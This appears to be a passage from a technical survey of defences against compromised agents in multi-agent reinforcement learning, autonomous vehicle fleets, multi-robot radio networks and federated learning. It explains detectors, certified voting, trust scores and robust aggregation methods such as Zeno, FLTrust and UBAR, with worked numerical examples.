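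The agent then scores the teammate's action by dividing that action's predicted probability by the highest predicted probability and taking the logarithm. Suppose the prediction is 60% left, 30% right and 10% stay. Going left scores 0, going right scores log(0.5) = −0.69, and staying scores log(1/6) = −1.79. Unlikely actions happen in normal play too, so the agent averages the scores over time and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

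Kazari and colleagues measured the detector with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked game looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In four simulated tasks, AUC was at least 0.979 when the attacker controlled a teammate's actions to do as much harm as possible, and at least 0.873 when the attacker altered the teammate's observations.

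They also built an attacker that knew how the detector worked, could compute its scores, and earned a reward for harming the team while keeping its actions predictable. In three tasks, it could avoid detection only by doing less harm. In a foraging task, it did as much harm as the strongest attack while the detector caught only about a fifth of the attacks. Kazari and colleagues suggest two reasons for this result. Teammates that see very different things can't predict one another well, and if a task needs close coordination, a small change in one agent's behaviour is enough to ruin it.

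If the agent averages over the whole game, good behaviour early on also hides later attacks. Suppose a teammate scores −0.2 per step for 50 steps, then an attacker takes over and scores −2. After ten more steps, the average is only −0.5. An attacker that builds up a reputation before it lies poses the same problem. In one StarCraft task, attacks that began partway through a game took about 20 steps to detect, instead of fewer than ten.

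Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to agents that choose actions from a continuous range, such as robots that decide how hard to drive each motor. They replaced the average with a running sum that never falls below zero, like the one Urbina and colleagues tested on the water plant, so an agent cannot build up credit through past good behaviour.

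The new score measures how far the action is from its predicted value, given the uncertainty of the prediction. If the predictions follow a normal distribution and the action consists of d numbers, the score has an average of −d/2 and a variance of d/2 in every situation, so one threshold works throughout the game. For a walking robot that sets four motors, the average is −2 and the standard deviation is 1.41. A teammate that scores −5 is 3 below the average, or 2.12 standard deviations. The detector subtracts an allowance of 0.5 and adds the result, 1.62, to a running sum. If the teammate keeps scoring −5, the sum grows by 1.62 at every step until it passes the limit. A second sum rises when a teammate's actions match the predictions more closely than expected.

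The table gives the team's total reward and the AUC for three attacks in four tasks. In the strongest attack, a network learned to choose the most harmful actions. In the random attack, the teammate acted at random. The small-change attack slightly shifted each of the teammate's normal actions.

| Task | Reward without attack | Strongest attack | Random attack | Small-change attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
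| Walking robots | −12.7 | −107.6 (AUC 0.996) | −75.6 (0.995) | −42.7 (0.674) |
| Chasing a target | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 68.1 (0.843) | 90.4 (0.653) |
| Chasing with messages | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 30.4 (0.677) | 34.7 (0.884) |
| Moving a ball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 202.1 (0.997) | 215.1 (0.581) |

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very little effect can escape the detector. Their results support this in the ball task, where the hardest attack to detect reduced the team's reward by 6%, but not in every task. In the chasing task with messages, random actions reduced the team's reward by 19%, about two thirds as much as the strongest attack did, and the detector performed little better than chance. In the walking task, small changes did about a third as much damage as the strongest attack, and the detector's AUC was 0.674.

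Attacks designed to evade the new detector were easier to catch than in 2023, with an AUC of at least 0.876, though some still reduced the team's reward by more than a third. The detector also worked when the attacker controlled two teammates.

These detectors raise an alarm but do not respond to it. They also judge agents by their actions, so they can miss one that acts normally while sending false messages. The Byzantine agent in Xue and colleagues' tests changed only its messages, so a detector would find nothing unusual in its actions. Its deceived teammates would act strangely, and a team that removed every agent with a bad score could remove them and keep the agent that deceived them. Action scores are most useful when combined with a check of the messages that a strangely acting agent recently received.

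The table below compares the designs. Only the detectors keep a running score for each agent. The other two assess each moment separately, although the drone filter stores recent messages to compare with new ones.

| Design | What it judges | Running score per agent | What happens next | Attack examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudzītis and Chiumento | Each message | No | The drone replaces the message | No |
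| Yu and colleagues | Each message | No | The agent gives the message less weight | Yes |
| Kazari and colleagues, 2023 | A teammate's actions | Yes, an average | The agent raises an alarm | No |
| Kazari and colleagues, 2025 | A teammate's actions | Yes, a running sum | The agent raises an alarm | No |

Like reputation, a running score can catch small, persistent deviations but depends on stable identities. ADMAC's weights don't depend on who sent a message, so an attacker gains nothing by using a trusted teammate's name, but a teammate's past false messages also don't reduce the weight of its next one.

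### A vote with a guarantee

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that holds however the attacker changes the messages, provided it changes few enough of them. Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. As Rudzītis and Chiumento describe the method, the agent repeatedly draws a random subset of the messages it has received and works out which action it would take with only those. It then takes the action chosen most often. According to Yu and colleagues, the defence assumes that fewer than half of the received messages are harmful.

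How many false messages a vote can withstand also depends on how many messages go into each subset. This follows from counting. Suppose the agent receives n messages, C of them are false, and each vote uses k messages. Subsets with only true messages are in the majority if

(n − C choose k) > ½ · (n choose k)

where "n choose k" is the number of different subsets of k messages that n messages contain. When each vote uses one message, this reduces to C < n/2, which is the condition of fewer than half. Larger subsets need fewer liars, because one false message spoils every subset that includes it. For an agent that receives ten messages, the numbers are as follows:

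| Messages per vote | Share of subsets that include any one message | Most false messages that still leave an untainted majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 2 |
| 3 | 30% | 1 |
| 4 | 40% | 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 |

If one action then wins more than half of all possible votes, at least one of those votes came from a subset of honest messages, so the attacker can't make the agent take an action that no such subset would have led to. If this holds at every step, the agent does at least as well as it would with only the least favourable k honest messages each time, though that may still be poor. The guarantee doesn't hold when no action wins a majority. The number of subsets also grows quickly. With twenty messages and three per vote, there are 1,140. If the agent samples only some of them at random, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

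The condition limits the number of false messages, but a real attacker may exceed that limit. In some of their tests, Yu and colleagues altered each message with a probability of 0.3. At that rate, an agent that receives four messages gets at least two false ones about 35% of the time, and the guarantee does not apply in those cases.

The middle column of the table also explains why voting can hurt performance when every teammate is honest. Suppose one of ten teammates has found the prey and the other nine are still searching. With two messages per vote, the finder's message appears in only 20% of the subsets. The other 80% of votes are cast without it, so if they agree on where to search next, the agent ignores the find. A single false message is sure to be outvoted only if it appears in fewer than half of the subsets, and a single true message appears in just as many. Any vote that always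 withstands one false message can therefore also overrule one true message that no other teammate can confirm.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, the voting method gave some protection under attack, but it did so badly without an attack that its overall performance suffered. They attribute this to the loss of information that only one agent has. Yu and colleagues designed a rival method and trained the voting agents themselves, but their explanation is consistent with the counting. Their teams of five are also an unfavourable size for voting. If one of an agent's four teammates is lying, the agent can keep an untainted majority only by using a single message per vote, so it can never combine what two teammates know.

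This drawback is smaller when teammates see the same things. If each vote is based on one message and the agent has ten teammates, it is certain to act on the prey's position only when at least six of them report it.

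## Robot fleets that check identity and position

Fleets that assign work by position can check some messages much more directly than the teams described so far. Satellite signals, cameras and radio receivers can all supply separate evidence of where the sender is, whereas an agent that receives a learned list of numbers has little to compare it with.

*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) studies a fleet of autonomous vehicles that serves pickup requests while some vehicles report false locations. A central server uses these reports to plan. The vehicles don't merge learning parameters, so false data can enter only through observations. It can still do lasting harm, because passengers who wait too long cancel.

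### How a false location enters the plan

Every minute, the server matches waiting passengers with vehicles. It chooses the matches with the lowest total when it adds the travel time from each vehicle's reported location to the pickup point and the length of the trip. It recalculates the matches as the situation changes, so a passenger's vehicle can change until one arrives. A request that waits too long expires.

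Suppose a passenger wants an 8-minute trip and an honest vehicle is 3 minutes away, for a total of 11 minutes. A compromised vehicle 10 minutes away should have a total of 18, but if it reports that it is already at the pickup point, its total drops to 8 and it gets the job. The honest vehicle turns to other work, perhaps after driving most of the way, and the compromised vehicle never picks up the passenger. If the compromised vehicle repeats its claim every minute, the request can expire with a willing vehicle close by.

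The server then plans with the wrong location for the vehicle and a wrong prediction of what it will do. Francos and colleagues let the attackers coordinate and gave them considerable knowledge, including the matching rule and the locations of the honest vehicles. Each attacker kept one fixed identity, and nobody tampered with the server.

The cost is the number of waiting requests plus all the requests that have expired so far. A fleet is stable if its average cost stays finite over an unlimited time. This test is strict, because a fleet that lost one request a day forever would fail it.

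### Planning by rollout

The matching rule considers only the present. It might send the last free vehicle in the city centre on a trip to the outskirts just before the evening rush. Rollout planning improves on a simple rule like this one, called the base policy, by simulating what happens next:

1. The planner starts with the actions that the base policy proposes for all the vehicles.
2. It takes one vehicle and lists the other things that vehicle could do now.
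3. For each option, it simulates the next few minutes many times, with new requests drawn from records of past demand. After the first simulated minute, every vehicle follows the base policy.
4. It keeps the option with the lowest average cost, then moves on to the next vehicle.

In the main experiments, the planner simulated 100 possible futures of 10 minutes each. It used the same futures for every option so that no option won by chance because its simulated passengers were easier to serve. Planning for one vehicle at a time keeps the computation manageable. With 35 vehicles and five options each, the planner would compare 175 options instead of about 3 × 10²⁴ combinations.

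In the standard theory, rollout does no worse than its base policy, but this assumes that the simulated vehicles behave like the real ones. In the simulation, a compromised vehicle collects its passenger at once, drops them off and collects another, all within the simulated ten minutes. The planner therefore overestimates the fleet's capacity and may send honest vehicles away from the passengers who need them. The base policy makes the same mistake only for the current minute.

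### Trust in each vehicle

The server keeps two scores for each vehicle. The first, location trust, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliable the vehicle's reported position looks. Francos and colleagues calibrated it on recordings of real satellite-navigation spoofing, with about 158,000 observations from an aerial vehicle and 69,000 from ground vehicles. The recordings include signal strength, the number of satellites in view and whether the measured distances to them agree.

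In the fleet simulation, the score varies at random around an average that falls as the lie grows:

average trust = T_honest − (T_honest − T_spoofed) · Δ

T_honest and T_spoofed are the average scores for honest and spoofed signals. Δ is the distance between the reported position and an independent estimate of the true one, as a fraction of the longest trip on the map. The server averages each vehicle's last 67 scores, one per minute, and removes the vehicle if the average is below 0.6729. The average for honest signals is 0.7629.

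By these numbers, the location score can hardly detect small lies. If a vehicle always lied by 10% of the longest trip, its average score would be 0.7629 × 0.9 = 0.687, even if fully spoofed signals scored zero. That is above the limit, so the server would remove the vehicle only by chance.

Behavioural trust measures whether the vehicle does its work. Each vehicle starts with 1 point for good behaviour and 1 for bad, and its score is the good points divided by the total. Collecting a passenger adds 0.25 good points. If a request expires, the vehicle last assigned to it gets 0.25 bad points. Any vehicle that should have reached the passenger in time but didn't also gets 0.25 bad points, even if the server has since given the job to another vehicle. The server removes a vehicle when its score is 0.1 or lower and the evidence is strong enough.

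A vehicle that never collects anyone needs 32 of these penalties before its score falls to 1/(2 + 32 × 0.25) = 0.1. One expired request can bring two penalties, so at least 16 requests must fail first. Each passenger it collects allows it nine more penalties, so a vehicle that collects one passenger for every nine penalties is never removed. Francos and colleagues say they did not test attackers that mix good and bad service.

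A low enough score on either measure permanently removes a vehicle. A vehicle counts as cooperative only if both scores are high. Any other remaining vehicle is a suspect and keeps getting work while the server collects more evidence. The planner then runs rollout with the remaining vehicles. Trust decides only whether a vehicle is in the plan, so a suspect's report counts as much as a cooperative vehicle's.

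### What smaller lies cost the attacker

Francos and colleagues tested the system in simulation on the road network of central San Francisco, which has 1,026 intersections, with passenger demand based on real taxi records. Most runs covered two days with 35 honest vehicles and a varying number of compromised ones. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

Without monitoring, the cost kept growing in every attack tested, and one compromised vehicle was enough to make a stable fleet unstable. However, the fleet had almost no spare capacity, because 35 honest vehicles is about the fewest that can keep up with this demand. Under the strict definition of stability, "unstable" also means only that requests kept expiring, not that service collapsed.

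The attackers could limit the size of their lies to avoid detection, and the experiments compared limits of 10% and 50% of the longest trip. The tighter limit gave the attackers less influence because it left fewer passengers within their reach. The area within reach grows with the square of the limit, so if requests were spread evenly over the map, the 10% limit would cover about a twenty-fifth as many requests. The tighter limit also made the attackers harder to detect because it brought their location trust closer to that of honest vehicles. Even with the smaller lies, the cost kept growing.

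The two scores detected different attackers. Location trust found some attackers sooner, when their lies were large. Behavioural trust took longer but didn't depend on the size of the lie, and it removed no honest vehicles in this comparison. Using both scores gave the lowest cost and left the fewest attackers in the fleet, while removing few honest vehicles.

Rollout without monitoring left large backlogs and a growing number of expired requests. With monitoring, the fleet removed attackers as evidence accumulated, but it could still remain unstable when the planner simulated only 10 minutes ahead. Simulating 20 minutes ahead made it stable. When both used monitoring, rollout clearly beat the base policy in a fleet with one attacker and 49 honest vehicles, 40% more than in the main tests, with the planner looking 30 minutes ahead. Spare capacity matters because the fleet has to clear the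 backlog that builds up before it detects the attackers.

The simulation also made the position check easier than it would be on a real street, because it used the vehicle's true location as the independent estimate. A real fleet needs another source, such as roadside sensors, that the attacker can't falsify too. Permanent removal is also a harsh penalty for missing passengers, because traffic jams and breakdowns can make an honest vehicle miss them.

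The study also assumes that a removed vehicle can't return under a new name, and so leaves out Sybil attacks.

### Radio signals as evidence of identity

Stephanie Gil, who co-wrote the fleet study, had worked on Sybil attacks earlier. *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) used the radio signal that carries a message as evidence of who sent it. A signal arrives from a particular direction, and often from several, because walls and objects reflect it. A sender can put any name and position in a message, but it can't choose how its surroundings reflect the signal. Gil and colleagues preferred this evidence to digital keys because keys are hard to distribute and keep up to date when robots often join and leave.

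Measuring the direction of a signal normally takes a large set of antennas. One flying robot does it with only two, 20 cm apart, by spinning on the spot while it receives, which gives measurements from many angles, like those of a larger set. From these it builds a fingerprint of the received power in each direction, using the ratio of the signals at its two antennas. If a sender changes its transmit power to imitate different robots, both signals change by the same factor, so the ratio and the fingerprint stay the same.

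The robot then gives every client a confidence score:

confidence = honesty × (1 − similarity to client 1) × (1 − similarity to client 2) × …

Honesty measures how well the signal's direction matches the position the client reports. Similarity measures how closely two clients' fingerprints match. A client's score is its honesty multiplied by (1 − similarity) for each of the other clients. If one attacker poses as six clients, the six fingerprints are nearly identical, so their similarities to each other are close to 1 and all six scores are close to 0. An honest client with an honesty of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.02 to each of nine others scores 0.9 × 0.98⁹ = 0.75.

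Two honest robots in the same direction from the receiver can look like one robot. Gil and colleagues tested this in a chamber that absorbs reflections, with a genuine client and an attacker 12 metres from the receiver. When both were in the same direction, the genuine client's score, like the attacker's, was far below 1. When they were 3 degrees apart, which is about 60 cm at that distance, the genuine client's score was close to 1. In an ordinary room, reflections were enough to tell the two apart even when they were in line. The test is therefore harder to do in an open field than in a cluttered building.

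The main experiment used one flying robot and up to ten genuine clients in a room with obstacles. The robot treated clients with a confidence below 0.5 as fake. The comparison method judged clients by signal strength alone.

| Attacker | Fingerprints: fakes caught | Fingerprints: genuine clients flagged | Signal strength: fakes caught | Signal strength: genuine clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
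| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Changing its transmit power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

All of these percentages are consistent with counts out of 27 fake and 33 genuine clients. If so, the rise from 3.0% to 6.1% for a moving attacker is one client, too few to show that movement causes more errors. The gap between the two methods is much larger when the attacker changes its power, at 7 of the 27 fake clients and 8 of the 33 genuine ones.

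The scores also improved the robots' work. In one test, two flying robots positioned themselves close to the clients they served in a room of 8 by 10 metres. Fake clients drew them an average of 3.77 metres from the best positions. When the robots weighted each client by its confidence score, they stayed within about 2 cm of those positions. In another test, a delivery robot had two genuine clients and six fake ones. It flew 41.8 metres on average without a defence, 20.9 metres with the signal-strength method and 12.1 metres with fingerprints. The shortest route to the genuine clients alone averaged 10.9 metres.

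A delivery robot either visits a client or doesn't, so a wrong decision wastes a whole trip. Weighting limits the harm from a wrong score, so Gil and colleagues recommend it wherever the task allows.

They also proved bounds on the average confidence score, which are close to 0 for fake clients and close to 1 for genuine ones. An individual client can still get a misleading score. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) notes that such guarantees can only be probabilistic, because noise affects every radio signal.

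Small robots may not have room for two widely spaced antennas, or may be unable to spin. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) describes a robot that carries small tags and makes them reflect incoming signals one after another. The reflections vary with the sender's location, so identities that produce similar reflections probably belong to one robot.

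### Two errors and a threshold that learns

A radio test can also check whether a message comes from its claimed sender. *IoT Security Techniques Based on Machine Learning* (2018) describes the usual method, in which the receiver compares a feature of the signal, such as its strength, with its record for that sender and rejects the message if the difference exceeds a threshold. The receiver can reject a genuine message (a false alarm) or accept a spoofed one (a missed detection).

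Suppose the strength of a genuine signal differs from the record by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 decibels (dB). A spoofer's signal is on average 6 dB stronger than the record, with the same random error. The table shows both types of error for four thresholds, and the number of mistakes in 100 messages when 10 or 50 are spoofed.

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed detections | Mistakes if 10 are spoofed | Mistakes if 50 are spoofed |
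|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dB | 31.7% | 2.3% | 28.8 | 17.0 |
| 3 dB | 13.4% | 6.7% | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| 4 dB | 4.6% | 15.9% | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| 5 dB | 1.2% | 30.9% | 4.2 | 16.0 |

The best of these thresholds is 5 dB when few messages are spoofed and 3 dB when half are. At about 3.4 dB, both error rates are around 9%, so the receiver makes about nine mistakes per 100 messages however often the spoofers send. That makes 3.4 dB the receiver's safest choice if the spoofers only want to cause as many mistakes as possible.

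A receiver can calculate this threshold only if it knows the size of the random errors and the spoofer's usual signal strength. Liang Xiao, who later led the drone work at Xiamen, addressed this problem in *PHY-Layer Spoofing Detection With Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks*, which treats the test as a game between receiver and spoofers. The receiver uses Q-learning to find the threshold. According to Uprety and Rawat, it chooses from a set list of levels, and in a simulation with one genuine sender and three spoofers this worked better than a fixed threshold. The study also tested the method indoors with programmable radios.

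To learn faster, the method uses a second algorithm, Dyna-Q, in which the receiver also learns a simple model of its surroundings and trains on simulated steps between real ones. *A Survey of Machine Learning-based Physical-Layer Authentication in Wireless Communications* (2024) describes a later version by the same group for receivers with several antennas. This version trains first on the steps that would change its estimates most. In simulation, it detected spoofing better than plain Q-learning when the radio channel kept changing.

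Q-learning needs a reward, so the receiver must eventually find out whether it made a mistake. The radio signal can't show this, since it is what the receiver misjudged. A slower check, such as a digital signature on some messages, could. But an attacker with a stolen key would also pass that check, and the receiver would learn from those successes to loosen its threshold. *Deep Learning-Aided 6G Wireless Networks* (2022) points out that radio tests can catch an attacker that has the sender's credentials. Relying on signatures for the reward weakens this advantage, which is one of the main ones radio tests have.

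### When the sender or receiver moves

A record of a sender's signal is useful only while the sender and receiver stay roughly where they were. Doubling the distance between them in open air weakens the signal by 6 dB, which is also the usual gap between a genuine sender and a spoofer in the example above. A drone that flies from 50 to 100 metres away therefore looks as suspicious as the spoofer, and the receiver rejects most of its messages. The finer details of a channel change even faster. Indoors, the pattern of reflections can change completely when a drone moves about half a wavelength. Gil and colleagues used radio signals with a wavelength of 5.4 cm, so a drone moving at 10 metres per second would travel half a wavelength in under 3 milliseconds.

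If the receiver updated its record after every message it accepted, the record would keep up with a moving sender. But a spoofer could then shift the record in small steps by changing its signal slowly, as the forger shifted the drone's Q-values. Predicting the signal from the sender's reported position would help only if the report were true.

Another option is to compare two measurements made at the same time, which requires no old record. The fingerprint test does this by comparing the clients with one another. *Reinforcement Learning Based PHY Authentication for VANETs* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues) applies a similar idea to a phone that connects to a computer in the same car. Both devices pass the same radio transmitters along the route, so their recordings of the surrounding signals should match, while an attacker elsewhere should record different signals. Reinforcement learning chooses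 the settings of the test. *Learning-Based Rogue Edge Detection in VANETs with Ambient Radio Signals* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2018) explains that impostors are harder to detect in vehicle networks than indoors because vehicles move quickly and the network is large. Comparing surrounding signals works only for devices that travel together, so it doesn't suit a swarm whose drones spread out.

### Who sent a message and whether it is true

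A radio trace gives evidence of who sent a message, while a position check tests whether the reported location is true. The compromised vehicles in San Francisco sent false locations under their own names, so an identity test alone would accept all their messages. A position check alone would miss an attacker that uses a stolen identity but reports its true location.

The direction of a signal can be evidence of both a sender's identity and its position. Gil and colleagues' similarity measure tests whether several names belong to one transmitter, and their honesty measure tests whether the sender is where it reports to be. The fleet server's behavioural score instead measures whether a vehicle does its work, wherever it is.

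Radio evidence can only partly tie a reputation to one robot, because the fingerprint test compares only names in use at the same time. An attacker that drops one name and later returns from another place under a new one looks like a robot that has just joined.

Neither kind of evidence can establish whether a Q-value is accurate, so the receiver still has to compare learning parameters with its own experience.

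## Federated learning that tests shared updates on local data

Researchers have studied this comparison most closely in federated learning, where many participants train one model without handing over their data. Google uses it to improve next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, and more than ten pharmaceutical companies use it for drug discovery, according to Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*. Each round of training has three steps:

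1. A server sends the current model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains the model a little further on its own data and sends back an update, which is the change it made to every weight.
3. The server combines the updates and applies the result to the model.

The server usually averages participants' updates, giving more weight to those with more data, so a single malicious participant can move the model's parameters to any values. Some attackers want the model to fail on all inputs, while others want it to fail only on inputs they choose, such as images with a small mark in one corner.

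The server normally has no data of its own, because the data stay with the participants. It can compare the updates with one another, for example by using a median or medoid, but that fails when most of them are false. Three early methods, from 2018 to 2020, instead test each update on data that the receiver has collected itself.

### Zeno: trying out each update

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, have the server try out every update on a few examples of its own. They measure the result with the loss, a number that is higher when the model's predictions are worse. Participants send gradients, which describe how the loss rises as each weight increases, so the server subtracts them from the weights. It gives each gradient u a score:

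score = f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here x is the current weights, f is the loss on the server's examples and γ is the learning rate. The first two terms measure how much the update would lower the loss. In the last term, ‖u‖ is the length of the gradient and ρ is a small constant. This term lowers the score of large updates because a large false update does more harm than a small one. The server ranks the updates by score, drops the b lowest and averages the rest.

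Suppose the model has a single weight, now at 4, and the loss is (x − 10)², so the best value is 10 and the current loss is 36. With γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, five participants might score as follows:

| Participant | Gradient | Loss after the update | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −12 | 23.0 | 11.5 |
| Honest | −10 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| Liar, tiny update | 1 | 37.2 | −1.2 |
| Liar, reversed sign | 12 | 51.8 | −17.3 |
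| Liar, huge update | 200 | 676.0 | −1,040.0 |

With b = 3, the server averages the two honest gradients and moves the weight to 5.1. The plain average of all five would move it to 0.2. The median is the tiny false gradient, which would move it to 3.9, also the wrong way. If the server dropped only two updates, the average would include the tiny false gradient, but the weight would still move to 4.7.

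Zeno therefore needs only one honest participant, provided b is at least the number of liars. Setting b too high weakens the proof's bound on the remaining error, which has a term proportional to (b − q + 1)(m − q)/(m − b)², where m is the number of participants and q the number of liars. With 12 liars among 20 participants, raising b from 12 to 16 makes this term 20 times larger, partly because the server then averages four updates instead of eight.

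Xie and colleagues tested Zeno with 20 participants that trained a network to classify small photographs. Zeno scored each update on only four images. When 12 participants sent gradients with the sign reversed, it was the only method that avoided complete training failure, although it learned more slowly than without the fault. When 8 were faulty, even plain averaging did well, because the 12 honest gradients outweighed the reversed ones.

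The server draws its test images after the updates arrive, so an attacker cannot tailor an update to them. But a test on ordinary images would probably miss an attack on a few chosen inputs, because such an attack leaves the other predictions intact. The server also needs suitable data. When participants have different data, the proof assumes that the server holds the whole dataset, as it might when it distributes work to volunteers' computers. Most federated learning is designed so that the server does not hold the participants' data.

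### FLTrust: comparing directions

Cao and colleagues ask for much less data, about 100 trusted examples. The server's owner can collect these by hand, as Google does by having employees type on its keyboard. In each round, the server trains the current model on the trusted examples, just as a participant would, and uses its own update to judge the others:

1. It measures the angle between each participant's update and its own. The cosine of this angle is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The trust score is the cosine, or 0 if the cosine is negative.
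2. It stretches or shrinks each update to the length of its own.
3. It averages the results, weighted by trust score.

An update is a set of changes to add to the model's weights. Suppose the model has two weights and the server's own update is (3, 4), which has a length of 5.

| Participant | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, similar data | (4, 3) | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
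| Honest, different data | (0, 2) | 0.80 | (0, 5) |
| Attacker, opposite direction | (−30, −40) | 0 | no weight |
| Attacker, partly right direction | (50, 0) | 0.60 | (5, 0) |

The weighted average is about (2.9, 2.9). The plain average would be (6, −8.75), which moves the second weight the wrong way. The last attacker still has some influence, but after rescaling, its update of 50 counts for no more than an update of 5.

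In one test, 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Each digit was more common in some participants' data than in others'. Without an attack, the model misclassified 4% of the test images with plain averaging and 5% with FLTrust. With median aggregation, an attack designed for that method raised the error to 43%. With FLTrust, an attack designed for it by attackers who knew every participant's data and updates raised the error only to 6%. When all participants had similar data, FLTrust's error stayed at 4% even with 60% of them malicious.

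The 100 examples were too few to train a good model, and a server that used only them misread 21% of the images. But they were enough to judge the participants, who had far more data. When Cao and colleagues also added the server's own update to the average with full trust, the error rose to 7% without an attack and to 94% under the attack designed for FLTrust. They suggest that the server's update, which is based on little data, reduces the influence of honest participants. An agent with little experience may therefore do better to use that experience only to check others. A drone that has used a channel many times has a much better reason to include its own Q-value in the merge.

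FLTrust's server calculates trust scores afresh in every round, so they aren't reputations. An attacker gains nothing from earlier good behaviour, but its earlier false updates don't lower its score either.

The proof covers any number of malicious participants, but it assumes that the trusted examples and all participants' data come from the same source. In the experiments, the method kept working as long as the trusted examples did not differ too much from the participants' combined data.

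### UBAR: distance first, then performance

Some federated systems have no server, so each participant has to judge its neighbours itself. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves how vulnerable such a network is when participants simply average their parameters. If every participant has four neighbours, an attacker that wants to shift a weight by 1 in a participant two links away adds 5 × 5 = 25 to a single message. Each participant averages its own value with its four neighbours' values, so each of the two averages along the way divides the change by five.

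Their defence, UBAR, closely resembles the drones' content check. A participant already has its own parameters and its own training data, so it needs no trusted examples from elsewhere. In each round it does the following:

1. It measures the distance between each neighbour's parameters and its own, and keeps a fixed share of the nearest neighbours.
2. It tests the parameters of those neighbours on a random sample of its own training data and keeps the ones that do at least as well as its own. If none does, it keeps the best of them.
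3. It averages the parameters it has kept, merges the result with its own and takes its own learning step.

The distance test takes little compute, but it can miss an update that has been falsified only slightly. The performance test catches more falsified updates but takes longer, so the distance test runs first to reduce the number of updates it has to check.

Suppose a participant's weight is 4 and the loss is (x − 10)² again. Its neighbours send 3.5, 5, 6, 12 and 30, of which 3.5 and 30 are false. If it keeps the nearest three, it drops 12 and 30. The remaining values of 3.5, 5 and 6 have losses of 42.3, 25 and 16. The participant's own loss is 36, so it also drops 3.5. The average of 5 and 6 is 5.5, and merging with ω = 0.5, the value in Guo and colleagues' tests, gives 4.75. However, the honest neighbour's value of 12 had the lowest loss, 4, and the distance test removed it because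 it was too far from the participant's own weight.

An attacker could exploit this by sending near-copies of its victim's parameters under several names. The copies would fill the shortlist and keep honest neighbours out. Because UBAR always keeps at least one value, the victim would merge its parameters with at least one of these copies. This would do little damage to the parameters, but the victim would learn almost nothing from anyone else.

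Guo and colleagues tested UBAR on image classification in a simulated network of 30 honest participants, where any two were linked with a probability of 0.4. They added Byzantine participants until these made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the network, and reported the accuracy of the worst honest participant. UBAR was the only method that stayed accurate under all three kinds of attack at every share of Byzantine participants.

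On a server with a graphics processor, UBAR spent 0.55 seconds per round checking its neighbours' parameters and 0.04 seconds on its own training. Krum took 4.36 seconds and Bulyan, which combines Krum with a median, took 16.22, because both compare every pair of neighbours. UBAR's computation grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours, but a small drone might still struggle to test several large networks in every round.

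UBAR also needs to know what share of a participant's neighbours is honest. Guo and colleagues set this at 40% and suggest that a participant with no estimate should assume one honest neighbour. It would then consider only the neighbour whose parameters are closest to its own, so one attacker sending a near-copy of those parameters could exclude everyone else. Their abstract claims a guarantee against any number of Byzantine participants, but *Screen Before You Fetch* points out that UBAR has no proof of convergence. The main evidence is therefore the simulations, in which everyone's data came from the same source.

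Later methods still have each participant compare its neighbours with itself. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, lists UBAR alongside the clipping rule and the shrinking threshold of BALANCE, both from the worked example. Those two use only distance, so they avoid the computation that the performance test needs but lose its protection against harmful parameters that are close to the participant's own. *Screen Before You Fetch* describes SketchGuard, which reduces communication by having a participant screen a short compressed version of each neighbour's parameters before it fetches the full set. The participant makes an exact check after the fetch. Shrestha and Joshi's 2026 screening rule also keeps a record of each sender's past results.

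### Federated reinforcement learning

In federated reinforcement learning, participants share what they learned by trial and error but keep the records of their trials private. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hospitals that want to learn a policy for clinical decisions. Each has too few admission records to learn well alone, and the records are too sensitive to share.

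The server sends out the current policy, and each agent tries it in its own copy of the environment. The agent uses the rewards to estimate a policy gradient, which describes how to change the policy's weights to raise the total reward, and sends the gradient back. Attackers may send anything. The server uses medians of the gradients it received to filter out those that seem dishonest, then averages the rest.

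Reinforcement learning makes this harder than training on fixed data does. The same policy can earn very different rewards in different trials, so estimates are noisy and an attacker can hide a false update in the noise. The data also depend on the policy, so trials made under one policy don't represent another. In Fan and colleagues' method, the server handles both problems by running extra trials of its own as it improves the policy. It uses them to correct the averaged gradient, and reweights each trial by how likely it was under the old policy compared with the new one. For example, a trial that was half as likely under the old policy as under the new one counts half as much in the estimate for the old policy.

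They prove that the method works when fewer than half the agents are Byzantine. With K agents, of which a share α is Byzantine, the number of trials needed, relative to a lone agent and ignoring constant factors, is about

1/K^(2/3) + α^(4/3)

Eight honest agents would each need a quarter of the trials a lone agent needs. If one of the eight is Byzantine, the fraction rises to 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16. With 64 agents and the same share of Byzantine ones, it is 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. Adding more agents at that share keeps reducing the first term but leaves the second at 1/16, so the share of attackers limits the guaranteed saving.

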